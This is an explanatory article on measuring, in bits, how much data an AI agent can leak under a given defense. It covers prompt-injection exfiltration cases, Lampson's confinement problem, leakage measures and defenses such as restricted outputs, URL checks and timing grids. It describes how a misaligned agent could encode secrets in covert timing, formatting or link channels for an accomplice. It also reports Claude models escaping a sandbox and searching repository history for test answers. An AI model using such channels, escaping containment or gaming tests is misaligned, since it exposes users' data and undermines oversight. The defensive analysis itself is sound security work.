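# Measuring how many bits an AI agent can leak under a given defense

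## What does it mean for an AI agent to leak bits?

Quantitative information flow is a branch of computer security theory that measures, in bits, how much an observer can learn about a secret by watching a system. The theory was developed around ordinary programs, but it now matters in practice for AI agents, because many of them hold passwords, mail and company files while also reading material from strangers and sending things over the internet. A leak can be measured in bits whether the agent hands over everything it holds in one message or gives it away a little at a time through actions that each look harmless.

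### How an agent comes to leak

An AI agent is a language model that a developer has connected to software tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a calendar. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) write in *The LLMbda Calculus* that agents "plan, call tools, read untrusted data, and act on the results." The model produces text, a surrounding program turns some of it into actions, and the results come back as more text for the model to read.

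An agent's weak point is what it reads, because the user's request, a web page and an email from a stranger all reach the model as one run of text, and models cannot reliably tell whose instructions are whose. An outsider can therefore plant instructions in a page or an email to get an agent that reads them to follow them. This attack is called prompt injection. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term, explains that he took it from SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also depends on mixing trusted and untrusted text.

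Security engineers use the term exfiltration for passing a secret to an outsider who should not have it. According to Willison, prompt injection can lead to exfiltration only if the agent can reach private data, takes in content that an attacker might have written, and can communicate with the outside. The third condition is the hardest to define because almost any outward action will do. Loading an image or showing the user a link to click can be enough.

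Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, leaked a user's files even though it could send data only to an approved list of internet destinations. Anthropic, its developer, describes the case in *How we contain Claude across products* (2026). The list included Anthropic's own servers, because the product cannot run without them. The agent followed hidden instructions in a file in the user's folder, read other files there and sent them through the approved servers to an account that the attacker controlled. The attacker was PromptArmor, a security firm looking for the flaw. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic wrote. Willison logged the case in January 2026 in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, and Anthropic has since closed the gap.

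A smaller leak came to light that July. Claude's chat assistant could open only links that a fixed set of rules permitted, but a researcher still got it to reveal a user's name, home city and employer (Willison, 2026). Anthropic has fixed that leak too. In both cases, the agent leaked the data through actions that the software's rules allowed.

An agent may also leak data without an outside attacker. Anthropic lists "model misbehavior", meaning harmful actions that nobody asked for, as a separate risk from outside attacks. It reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running code) to finish a task, and have searched a code repository's history for the answers to a test. In both cases the models were taking shortcuts to an assigned goal, not stealing data. A misaligned agent, one that pursues aims its operators did not intend, could steal data deliberately.

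A misaligned agent would be a different kind of adversary from a hijacked one. Someone who plants an injection usually writes it before knowing the secret, and has to fit the whole scheme into text that the model will obey. A misaligned agent has already read the secret, so it can choose how to encode it and wait to act until it is less likely to be noticed. It may also have an outside accomplice, perhaps another AI system, who knows what to look for. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that two capable agents would not even need to meet beforehand, because they could use their common knowledge of the world to work out which facts are worth sending and how to label them. Cryptographers have also designed ways of hiding messages that no monitor with realistic computing power could detect, given strong assumptions about what the sender and receiver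 share. There is less evidence that present models can do all this unaided. Schroeder de Witt cites experiments in which simple hidden codes emerged, but calls the evidence on more secure schemes preliminary.

A misaligned agent can leak data with only two of Willison's three conditions, access to private data and a way to send it out. Keeping untrusted text away from the agent therefore doesn't prevent the leak. Limits on what can leave apply whatever the agent's reason for leaking, so measuring how much can get out is useful against both misaligned agents and outside attackers.

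### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists studied this problem long before language models existed. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives private data to a program written by someone else, which he called the service. The customer needs a way to be sure that the service will not pass the data to the service's owner. If the service does bad work, the customer can see the wrong outputs and complain, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

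Lampson listed the ways he could think of for the service to leak data. The service might write the data to a file that its owner can open, or send the owner a message. More subtly, it might hide the data in the bill, which the owner must see to get paid. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill would cut this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but cutting it to zero would take much more drastic measures. The service could also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, so that another program on the same machine could read the message from changes in the machine's speed. Although this signal is noisy, information theory provides encodings that get the message through, perhaps very slowly, as long as the effect on speed is not zero.

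Lampson called a path like this last one, which nobody meant to carry information, a covert channel, but he counted the bill as a legitimate channel. Many covert channels work through timing. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, define a timing channel as one that transmits information by when something happens rather than by what happens.

Forbidding the service any contact with other programs would stop every leak, but Lampson thought this rule quite impractical. He proposed instead that the customer should determine everything that goes into the channels. This is workable for the bill because the owner can publish the prices and the customer can work out the sum, though the service may refuse the job. For covert channels, the operating system would have to enforce the customer's choices, perhaps by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk operations,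 and this could take a lot of resources. A customer willing to accept some leakage could use fewer resources by limiting the covert channels' capacity, the most they can carry.

Measuring leaks in bits begins to matter for agents when users can check only whether the agent's behavior is plausible. Schroeder de Witt restates Lampson's story for a customer who cannot work out the bill herself and can check only that it looks roughly plausible. She can no longer fix what goes into the channel. Her only remaining guarantee is that the owner can recover no more than the channel's capacity multiplied by the number of messages. People who use agents are mostly in her position. They delegate a task because they do not want to work out each step, so they can seldom say exactly which page the agent should have opened, or at what minute.

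### Bits, secrets and channels

A bit of information halves the number of possibilities. Suppose somebody has picked one of the 64 squares of a chessboard and will answer yes-or-no questions about it. Asking whether it is in the left half leaves 32 squares, a second question leaves 16, and six well-chosen questions leave one, so the answers supply six bits. In general, n bits cut the number of possible secrets by a factor of 2 to the power n, so n is the base-2 logarithm of that factor.

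The number of bits leaked need not be whole. If all possibilities are equally likely, an observation that rules out a quarter of them leaks log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits. Under the same assumption, learning a four-digit PIN in full takes about 13.3 bits, because it has 10,000 possible values. When the possibilities are not equally likely, there is more than one reasonable way to count bits.

Fractions of a bit are worth tracking because they add up. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) derives a minimum for the number of replies an attacker needs, which is the size of the secret in bits divided by the most bits the attacker can gain from each reply. At 0.05 bits a reply, an attacker would need at least 266 replies to learn the PIN. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) reports the same relation in tests on seven language models, with attacks that included extracting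 a model's hidden instructions. The number of queries an attack needed was inversely proportional to the bits each query leaked.

The secret is the data to be protected, treated as one value from a set of possible values. It may be a password, which is one of a vast number of possible strings, or a fact with two possible values, such as whether a firm is planning a merger. A sink is a destination outside the trusted system that receives what the agent sends. A channel is any way in which what an outsider observes can depend on the secret. It is fully described by a table that gives the probability of each observation for each possible secret.

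Suppose an agent answers meeting requests with a yes or a no, and it answers no 90 percent of the time if a merger is coming and 10 percent of the time if none is. The replies never mention a merger, but they are still a channel. If the agent answered no equally often in either case, the replies would carry no information about whether a merger is coming.

How much a reply changes an attacker's beliefs also depends on the prior, the probabilities that the attacker assigns to the possible secrets before observing anything. With the same channel, a single no will raise the probability of a merger to 90 percent for an attacker who started at 50 percent, but only to about 8 percent for one who started at 1 percent.

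### An office agent and its defense

Suppose that a firm runs an office agent which holds a 128-bit access key, a string of 128 zeros and ones that opens the firm's files. The firm generated the key at random, so to an outsider every such string is equally likely. The agent reads mail from strangers. In each task, an outsider sees exactly three things:

- which one of 1,024 approved web pages the agent fetched;
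- whether it answered yes or no to a calendar invitation;
- in which of four time slots it acted.

The key is the secret, and the web servers and the sender of the invitation are sinks. In Lampson's terms, the fetched page and the calendar reply are legitimate channels, while the time slot is a covert one. The outsider may be a stranger who planted instructions in an email, or a misaligned agent's accomplice.

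Real office assistants face similar attacks. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports three flaws, disclosed on December 3, 2026, through which an email the user never opened could make Microsoft's assistant leak confidential data. Microsoft has patched all three, and the researchers who found them know of no customers affected. The made-up agent's list of observations is complete, which is an important simplification compared with any real agent. Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

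The firm's defense consists of the list of approved pages, the yes/no form of the reply and the four slots, all of which are part of the channel. If the firm dropped the list and let the agent fetch any address, the agent could write the whole key into one address. If the firm delayed every action until the same fixed moment, the timing would reveal nothing. Neither change would alter the language model. Lampson had already observed that confinement is a constraint that somebody can impose on a program when it runs, rather than an intrinsic property of the program. The number of bits therefore depends on both the agent and its defense, and the claim "this agent leaks five bits" is incomplete unless it names the defense. A different model behind the same defense might leak less in practice, because it resists injections better or does not try to leak, but the maximum the defense allows would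 be the same.

The description of the defense must also be accurate. Anthropic concluded from the Cowork case that approving a destination means approving everything an agent can do there, including uploads to other people's accounts. If the office agent can add anything of its own to a request, a fetch can reveal more than its choice among 1,024 pages.

A pass/fail test of this agent would record whether each attack obtained the key, and the attack success rate would be the share of attacks that did. Counting leaked bits measures how far an attack narrowed down the key. An attack that learned half of the key's digits and then stalled would count as a failure in the pass/fail test, even though it leaked 64 bits.

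## Which number should count as the size of a leak?

Leaking half of a random 128-bit key counts as 64 bits under every common definition, because all keys are equally likely and each possible observation rules out the same share of them. Most leaks are less regular. An agent may reveal the whole secret on rare occasions and almost nothing otherwise, or the attacker may already have a good idea of the secret. The definitions can then differ by 50 bits or more on the same leak, because they are based on different assumptions about the attacker's goal.

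### Entropy and guessing

The agent whose replies to meeting requests depend on a planned merger makes a convenient test case. Its channel is this table of probabilities:

| Secret | Agent answers no | Agent answers yes |
|---|---|---|
| Merger | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| No merger | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In the formulas below, x is a secret, y is an observation, and p(x) is the prior probability of x. Each entry in the table is p(y|x), the probability of y given x.

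The earliest work on measuring leaks used mutual information, according to *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019). The mathematician Claude Shannon had introduced it in the 1940s to study communication. It starts from Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H(X) = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ p(x)

This is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions an attacker needs to find the secret, if the attacker chooses the questions well. Mutual information is the average drop in entropy:

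I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains after the observation, averaged over all observations. Suppose the attacker initially gives the merger a 50 percent chance, which is an entropy of 1 bit. After either answer the attacker is 90 percent sure, and the remaining entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The mutual information is therefore about 0.53 bits.

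Min-entropy leakage depends only on the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. Before the observation, that chance is the probability of the likeliest secret. Afterwards the attacker picks the likeliest secret for each observation, and the overall chance is the sum of these cases. The leakage is the logarithm of the ratio:

min-entropy leakage = log₂ [ Σᵧ maxₓ p(x) p(y|x) ÷ maxₓ p(x) ]

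With the same even prior, the attacker's chance rises from 50 percent to 45 + 45 = 90 percent. That is a factor of 1.8, or about 0.85 bits.

The two measures give different results when the attacker starts by giving the merger only a 1 percent chance. The best guess is then "no merger", which is right 99 percent of the time. It remains the best guess even if the agent answers no, because a merger is still unlikely. Since the observation never changes the guess, the min-entropy leakage is exactly zero. The mutual information is small, about 0.025 bits, but it does reflect that the attacker has learned something.

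### Smith's two programs

By 2009 researchers were close to agreeing on mutual information as the standard measure of a leak. That year the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith published a pair of tiny programs to show what was wrong with it. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of course slides, reproduces the calculation for secrets of any length. Take a 64-bit secret number, with every value equally likely:

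- Program A prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1.
- Program B always prints the last 9 bits of the secret.

One secret in eight is divisible by 8, so Program A reveals all 64 bits an eighth of the time, which adds 8 bits to the average. The rest of the time, the attacker learns only that the secret is not divisible by 8. That is log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits, of information, and it adds 0.17 bits to the average. Program A's mutual information is therefore about 8.17 bits and Program B's is 9, so Program B is slightly worse by this measure.

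But Program A helps an attacker far more. An attacker who sees its output can name the whole secret one time in eight. With Program B's output, the attacker still has to guess the other 55 bits, and will be right one time in 2⁵⁵, or about one in 36 quadrillion. Before seeing any output, the attacker's chance of guessing the secret was one in 2⁶⁴. Program A multiplies that chance by about 2⁶¹ and Program B by 2⁹, so their min-entropy leakages are 61 bits and 9 bits.

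Mutual information does put some limit on how often an attacker can guess the secret. By Fano's inequality, the chance of guessing wrong is at least (H(X|Y) − 1) ÷ log₂(N − 1), where N is the number of possible secrets. For Program A, this limits the chance of success to about 14 percent, close to the true 12.5 percent. For Program B, the limit is about 16 percent, far above the true chance. No tighter version of the inequality could help enough with Program B, because Program A leaves slightly more entropy and the attacker still succeeds one time in eight.

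A filter on an agent's outgoing messages can behave like Program A. Suppose a hijacked agent puts its 128-bit key into a message, and the filter blocks such messages 999 times in 1,000. The mutual information is 0.128 bits. By the same measure, an agent that always reveals one binary digit of the key leaks 1 bit, almost eight times as much. But with the filter, the attacker has a one in 1,000 chance of getting the whole key, so the min-entropy leakage is about 118 bits.

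### What the attacker wants

An attacker who gets one guess at the whole secret is a basic threat, but not the only one. Smith compared Program A with Program C, which prints all but the last three bits of the secret. Program C also has a min-entropy leakage of 61 bits, but it always narrows the secret down to eight values and never reveals all of it. Smith conceded that a single number could hardly capture all such differences.

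Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, describe the attacker's aims with a gain function. It assigns a value g(w,x) to making the guess w when the secret is x. A guess need not be a value of the secret. It can be a set of candidates, a claim about part of the secret, or a decision not to guess. The attacker chooses whichever guess has the highest expected gain, both before and after the observation:

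gain before = max_w Σₓ p(x) g(w,x)

gain after = Σᵧ max_w Σₓ p(x) p(y|x) g(w,x)

The leakage under g is log₂(gain after / gain before). If g assigns 1 to a correct guess of the secret and 0 to a wrong one, this is the same as min-entropy leakage.

The ranking of Smith's programs can reverse when the attacker needs to guess only part of the secret. Suppose the attacker needs only the last 9 bits. Program B prints them, so the chance of success rises from 1 in 512 to certainty, a leak of 9 bits. With Program A, the chance rises to 65 in 512, a leak of about 6 bits. Program B is therefore worse for this secret-holder. It also ranks worse by mutual information, but for a different reason.

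Program A and Program C have different measured leaks when the attacker gets several guesses. Lecture slides from École Polytechnique use a gain function that equals 1 if the secret is among eight candidates the attacker names. Under this measure, the attacker always succeeds with Program C, and the leak is 61 bits. Program A's leak is 58 bits, because the attacker still succeeds only about one time in eight.

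The order reverses if a wrong guess is penalized, for example by locking the account and alerting the owner. Suppose the attacker gains 1 for a right guess, ½ for not guessing and 0 for a wrong guess. After seeing Program C's output, the attacker has a one-in-eight chance of being right and does better not to guess, so the output adds nothing to the expected gain and the leak is zero. Program A's attacker can tell when the output reveals the full secret, and guesses only then. This raises the expected gain from ½ to 9/16, a leak of 0.17 bits. The leak is small for a program that reveals an eighth of all secrets because an attacker who does nothing already gets half the maximum gain. Leakages under different gain functions therefore can't be compared directly.

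Gain functions can also give secrets unequal values. The earlier attacker, who thinks a merger has a 1 percent chance, might value spotting a merger 99 times as much as correctly ruling one out, since only a merger moves the share price. With gains of 1 and 1/99, either guess has an expected gain of 0.01 before the agent replies. Afterwards the attacker guesses "merger" on a no and "no merger" on a yes, and the expected gain rises by a factor of 1.8, to 0.009 + 0.009 = 0.018. The reply therefore leaks about 0.85 bits to this attacker, although it leaked nothing by min-entropy.

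### A cap on every attacker's gain

Evaluators seldom know what an attacker wants or already believes. Maximal leakage requires neither. Take the highest entry in each column of the channel's table, add these entries up, and take the logarithm:

maximal leakage = log₂ Σᵧ maxₓ p(y|x)

For the meeting replies this is log₂(0.9 + 0.9), or 0.85 bits. The formula depends on which secrets are possible, but not on their prior probabilities. Its value equals the min-entropy leakage when all secrets are equally likely, so the values for Smith's programs are again 61 and 9 bits.

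Maximal leakage matters because it caps the leakage under every non-negative gain function and every prior. Alvim and colleagues call this the Miracle Theorem, but the proof is short. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, argue essentially as follows. For a given observation y, the attacker's best guess adds max_w Σₓ p(x) p(y|x) g(w,x) to the expected gain. Replace each p(y|x) in that sum with the highest entry in y's column. Since no gain is negative, the sum can only grow. The highest entry is now a common factor, and what it multiplies is exactly the attacker's best gain before the observation. Adding up the observations gives

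gain after ≤ (sum of the column maxima) × gain before

so the ratio of the two gains can never exceed the sum of the column maxima.

The proof fails if gains can be negative. Suppose the attacker gains 1 for a right guess, −1 for a wrong guess and 0 for not guessing. Before seeing Program A's output, the attacker's best choice is not to guess, so the gain is zero. Afterwards the expected gain is one eighth, so the ratio is infinite. An evaluator can add a constant to make all the gains non-negative, but this shrinks the ratio, as the example with a locked account shows.

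Issa and colleagues show that the cap also holds for an attacker who wants something related to the secret, such as a password that affects the timing of someone's keystrokes. It still holds if the attacker decides what to guess only after the observation, counts a near miss as success, or makes several guesses. Maximizing over each of these kinds of attacker gives the same number. A designer who establishes a maximal leakage of 10 bits can therefore promise that no attacker's chance of success will rise by a factor of more than 1,024, without listing what attackers might want.

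Because the cap holds for every attacker, it may be far above what a particular attacker can gain. Alvim and colleagues prove that it can't be lowered and still hold for all of them. For any prior that gives every secret some chance, a gain function with gains in inverse proportion to the prior probabilities reaches the cap. The values of 1 and 1/99 in the merger example were chosen this way. Alvim and colleagues give the example of an imperfect cancer test with a maximal leakage of log₂ 1.83, or 0.87 bits. If one patient in 125 has cancer, the test's min-entropy leakage, which treats all correct guesses as equally valuable, is zero, because "no cancer" remains the best guess whatever the result. The cap is too pessimistic for an evaluator who knows that the attacker's situation resembles this one.

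Noise widens the gap between mutual information and maximal leakage. Suppose a covert timing channel signals a one-bit secret so faintly that the attacker reads it correctly only 51 percent of the time. If both values are equally likely, the mutual information is about 0.0003 bits, while the maximal leakage is log₂ 1.02, or about 0.03 bits, roughly a hundred times as much. Issa and colleagues find that when the secret and the observation have a joint bell-curve distribution, maximal leakage is infinite unless the two are independent. Adding random noise to an agent's timing may therefore do little to reduce maximal leakage. Rounding the timing to a few fixed slots does limit it, because maximal leakage cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possible observations.

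A ratio also doesn't show how likely the attacker is to succeed. Alvim and colleagues imagine 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password, and a program that reveals the password of one user chosen at random. If an attacker needs all 1,000 passwords, the chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still negligible. An attacker who needs only one password, from any user, goes from about one chance in a thousand to certainty. The leak is 10 bits in both cases. Alvim and colleagues therefore also study additive leakage, which is the gain after the observation minus the gain before. They suggest, as a rough rule, that a leak is significant only if both the ratio and the difference are large. This is a good reason for evaluators to report the attacker's chances of success along with the bits.

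In one respect maximal leakage is too lenient. Bultan (2021), in *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*, presents min-entropy as a worst-case measure. That is fair for the attacker's choice of guess, but both min-entropy leakage and maximal leakage still average over the observations, so a very revealing observation counts for less if it is rare. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) warns that such averaging can lead to a severe underestimate of the risk. The alternative is pointwise maximal leakage, a separate number for each observation:

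pointwise maximal leakage of y = log₂ [ maxₓ p(y|x) ÷ p(y) ]

Program A leaks 64 bits when it prints a multiple of 8, and 0.19 bits when it prints 1. If the filter on the agent's messages missed the 128-bit key once in a million times, the maximal leakage would fall to about 108 bits, but the message that got through would still leak all 128. Issa and colleagues average over observations deliberately, assuming that a designer can tolerate a disastrous one if it is rare enough. Whether one in a million is rare enough depends on how many messages the agent sends.

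### The case for Shannon's measure

Despite Smith's programs, several papers on leaks from language models still use mutual information. It is an average, which makes sense to measure when an attacker can ask thousands of questions and each reply gives away a little. *Bits Leaked per Query* puts the minimum number of queries at log(1/ε) ÷ I, where ε is the error rate the attacker will accept and I is the mutual information per query. When a model also showed its reasoning or the scores behind its choice of words, the leak grew by about 0.5 bits per query. The median number of queries needed for a jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to break its own rules, fell from thousands to tens, a pattern that no single guess would have revealed.

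The faint timing signal shows the same advantage. If the attacker observes it 1,000 times, with fresh noise each time, adding up the maximal leakages gives a limit of about 29 bits. That limit is useless because the secret has only 1 bit. Adding up the mutual informations gives about 0.29 bits, so the attacker will probably still be unsure of the secret.

An average is misleading when a program leaks some secrets completely and others hardly at all. Program A always prints the same output for a given secret, so its average of 8.17 bits is taken over different secrets. A firm with 1,000 such secrets would lose about 125 of them completely and almost nothing of the rest. If any one of those secrets is enough to open the firm's files, the average is the wrong number to report.

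Mutual information also obeys an exact chain rule. For two observations,

I(X; Y₁,Y₂) = I(X;Y₁) + I(X;Y₂|Y₁)

where the last term is the additional information in the second observation for someone who has already seen the first. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* uses the rule to divide the total leak in a conversation among the replies. Maximal leakage has only an inequality in place of this rule, and *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) likewise offers upper and lower bounds for the min-entropy and gain-function measures where Shannon's has an equation.

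Mutual information also tends to be easier to estimate from test runs, because rare secrets barely affect it. Maximal leakage gives every possible secret equal weight. Issa and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed to estimate it is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest secret, so plain sampling is infeasible for a 128-bit key.

Mutual information also measures the success of one kind of attacker. Alvim and colleagues show that it is the additive leakage for an attacker who announces a probability for every possible secret and earns the logarithm of the probability given to the true one. A forecaster or a gambler might have this gain function, but someone trying to break into a mailbox would not. Maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information, so showing that maximal leakage is low also shows that mutual information is low.

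An evaluator can report more than one measure. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which eight leading models had to protect a secret number while answering unrelated questions. It reports both how well an adversary could extract the number and an entropy in bits.

### Choosing a measure

Differential privacy is the best-known standard for releasing statistics about people. A randomized procedure satisfies it if adding or removing one person's entry in a database changes the probability of any set of answers by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. The definition compares pairs of databases and does not involve a prior or a guess. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2010), in *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow*, prove that a small ε limits both mutual information and min-entropy leakage, but that low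 leakage does not imply a small ε. If one very unlikely secret produces an answer that identifies it, the mutual information can be close to zero while ε is very large. A stricter version, local differential privacy, applies the same limit to any two secrets and caps maximal leakage at ε log₂ e, or about 1.44ε bits. For the meeting replies, the two entries in each column differ by a factor of 9, so this cap is log₂ 9, or 3.2 bits, while the true maximal leakage is 0.85 bits. Differential privacy is well suited to hiding one person's record among many. But for Programs A and B, ε is infinite because some outputs are impossible under some secrets, so it cannot distinguish a program that leaks 9 bits of a key from one that sometimes leaks all of it.

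The table matches each measure with the question it suits. The values are for Smith's programs, with all 64-bit secrets equally likely.

| Evaluator's question | Measure | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does an outsider learn on average, over many uses or many secrets? | Mutual information | 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| By what factor does the chance of guessing the whole secret in one try rise, given a known prior? | Min-entropy leakage | 61 bits | 9 bits |
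| By what factor does an attacker with a known aim gain, for example one who needs only the last 9 bits? | Leakage under a gain function | 6 bits | 9 bits |
| By what factor can any attacker gain, whatever the aim and the prior? | Maximal leakage | 61 bits | 9 bits |
| How much can the single most revealing observation give away? | Pointwise maximal leakage | 64 bits | 9 bits |
| How much likelier, in absolute terms, is a correct guess of the whole secret? | Additive leakage | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2⁵⁵ |
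| Does every observation remain about equally likely whichever secret is true? | Local differential privacy (ε) | No (infinite) | No (infinite) |

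## How can a leak be bounded before any attack is tried?

A designer can calculate an upper bound on a leak by counting the different things an outsider could see, without running test attacks or knowing how the language model behaves. The bound holds even if a misaligned agent and an accomplice have agreed on a code beforehand.

### The counting bound

Suppose that an outsider can see any one of M different observations. The formula for maximal leakage then adds up M probabilities, none of them greater than 1, so the sum is at most M:

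maximal leakage = log₂ Σᵧ maxₓ p(y|x) ≤ log₂ M

An attacker who controls the agent can choose every probability in the channel's table but cannot add columns, because the designer sets their number.

Mutual information is never larger than maximal leakage, so the same cap applies to it. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) also proves this for computer programs. An output cannot give more information about a secret than the output's entropy, which is at most log₂ M for M possible outputs. A program reaches the cap if the secret determines the output and all M outputs are equally likely. For programs that use no randomness, the largest possible leak is the same under Shannon's measure and min-entropy, according to *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011). The choice of measure therefore matters less for a cap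 than for an estimate.

In each task, the office agent fetches one of 1,024 pages, gives one of 2 replies and acts in one of 4 time slots. An outsider can therefore see 1,024 × 2 × 4 = 8,192 combinations, so each task can leak at most log₂ 8,192 = 13 bits. Over several tasks the combinations multiply, so the bits add. Nine tasks allow 117 bits and ten allow 130, so an attacker needs at least ten tasks to be certain of the 128-bit key. After nine tasks, the chance of guessing the key is at most 2¹¹⁷ ÷ 2¹²⁸, or one in 2,048.

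An agent could reach this cap by sending the next 13 bits of the key in each task, so no analysis of the same channel could give a lower cap.

The count has to include the option of doing nothing. Metere (2026) points out in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message. If the office agent could skip the fetch or ignore the invitation, there would be about 1,025 × 3 × 4 combinations, and the cap would rise to 13.6 bits.

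Free text raises the cap far more. Suppose the firm lets the agent add a note of 200 tokens to its yes or no. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time, and this model has a vocabulary of 100,000 of them. Each token can carry log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits, so the note adds about 3,322 bits to the cap. That is enough to leak the key almost 26 times, and eight tokens are enough to leak it once. Most strings of 200 tokens are gibberish, but they still count toward the cap because an attacker who planted the instructions doesn't need the note to make sense.

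### Defenses that lower the count

The simplest remedy for free text is a fixed list of answers. If the agent chose from 16 standard replies, the reply would carry 4 bits.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar restriction inside the agent. The paper splits the agent into a quarantined agent, which reads untrusted text but cannot act, and a privileged agent, which acts but never sees that text. The quarantined agent may pass on only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, and only a few of them at a time. The paper's shopping agent, for example, turns each customer review into two scores from 0 to 10, which leaves 121 possible results, or 6.9 bits per review, however long the review is. The attack success rate fell to zero in all three case studies, which covered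 shopping, scheduling and fixing software bugs.

Jacob and colleagues wanted to keep instructions out. A data type too narrow to hold an instruction can still be wide enough to hold a secret. Two 64-bit integers, for example, would hold the office agent's entire key. To limit leaks, a designer has to restrict the range of each number as well as its type.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites is not enough to stop an agent from leaking data through web addresses. An address can contain data as well as a destination, and the website that receives the request usually logs the whole address. Many trusted sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a request that starts at an approved site can end at an attacker's. A strict list also produces so many warnings that users learn to click through them.

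OpenAI's agents therefore check the exact address. They fetch a page automatically only if a separate web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found that address on the public web. Otherwise the system tells the agent to try another site or warns the user. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a similar rule for addresses that Google Chrome's agent makes up.

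Under this rule the agent can no longer write a secret into an address it makes up, but it can still choose among existing ones. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that this choice still leaks bits, and that OpenAI acknowledges it. By the counting bound, if an outsider could tell a million public addresses apart, each fetch would carry up to 20 bits, and leaking the 128-bit key would take at least seven fetches. With a billion addresses, each fetch would carry up to 30 bits, and the key would take at least five. A short list of pages is not dramatically safer than a long one, because halving the list removes only one bit per fetch.

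The bound depends on how many different fetches the outsider can tell apart. An outsider who can read the logs of only 100 pages sees either a visit to one of them or nothing, which gives 101 possibilities, or 6.7 bits. But the firm seldom knows which logs an attacker can read, so a safe count has to include every page. The bound also does not apply to a fetch if the user approves an unverified link, because the address can then contain anything.

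When an agent reads web pages only from stored copies, outsiders can't observe its fetches, so those fetches leak zero bits. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, an optional setting for people with sensitive data, limits browsing to such copies. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, no live request then leaves the company's network. The setting also turns off two major features, agent mode and deep research. OpenAI still does not guarantee that data cannot get out, and connected apps are one of the remaining risks.

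Messages to an approved destination can carry hidden data in their formatting. An agent can list the ten named fields of a structured message in 3,628,800 orders, so its choice of order can carry almost 22 bits, although the order means nothing to the recipient. Metere's system rewrites each message into one standard form, with fields sorted and invisible characters removed. Some variation is harder to remove because it is part of the content. An agent could signal through the average brightness of the pictures it sends, and giving them all the same brightness would spoil them. Metere instead rounds the brightness to eight levels, which caps this channel at 3 bits per picture.

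Timing works the same way. In Metere's tests, rounding sending times to a grid left about a fifth of the timing channel open, while sending at fixed intervals closed it. Even then, an agent that can choose whether to send in each of 24 hourly slots can leak up to 24 bits a day. To prevent this, the system has to fill the empty slots with dummy messages that the observer cannot tell from real ones.

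A rate limit doesn't change how many bits each task can leak, but it slows the leak. If the office agent could do only five tasks a day, the full key could not leak before the second day.

The table applies some of these changes to the office agent, one at a time except where it says otherwise.

| Version of the office agent | Possible observations per task | Cap per task | Fewest tasks to leak the key |
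|---|---|---|---|
| As first described | 8,192 | 13 bits | 10 |
| Acts only at one fixed moment | 2,048 | 11 bits | 12 |
| Reads stored copies of pages | 8 | 3 bits | 43 |
| Reads stored copies and acts at one fixed moment | 2 | 1 bit | 128 |
| Chooses from 16 standard replies | 65,536 | 16 bits | 8 |
| May fetch any of a million public pages | 8 million | 22.9 bits | 6 |
| May add a note of 200 tokens | about 8 × 10¹⁰⁰³ | 3,335 bits | 1 |

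### Labels and zero flow

Information-flow control is a defense that labels data by sensitivity or trust and blocks the flows that the labels forbid. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which gives all data two labels. One lists who may read the data, and the other records whether it comes from a trusted source. Anything the agent derives from several pieces of data gets the strictest combination of their labels. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

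Before each tool call, an ordinary program checks the labels against the firm's policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if everything that led to it is trusted, and it may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The second rule does not stop an injection from steering the agent, but it limits the damage.

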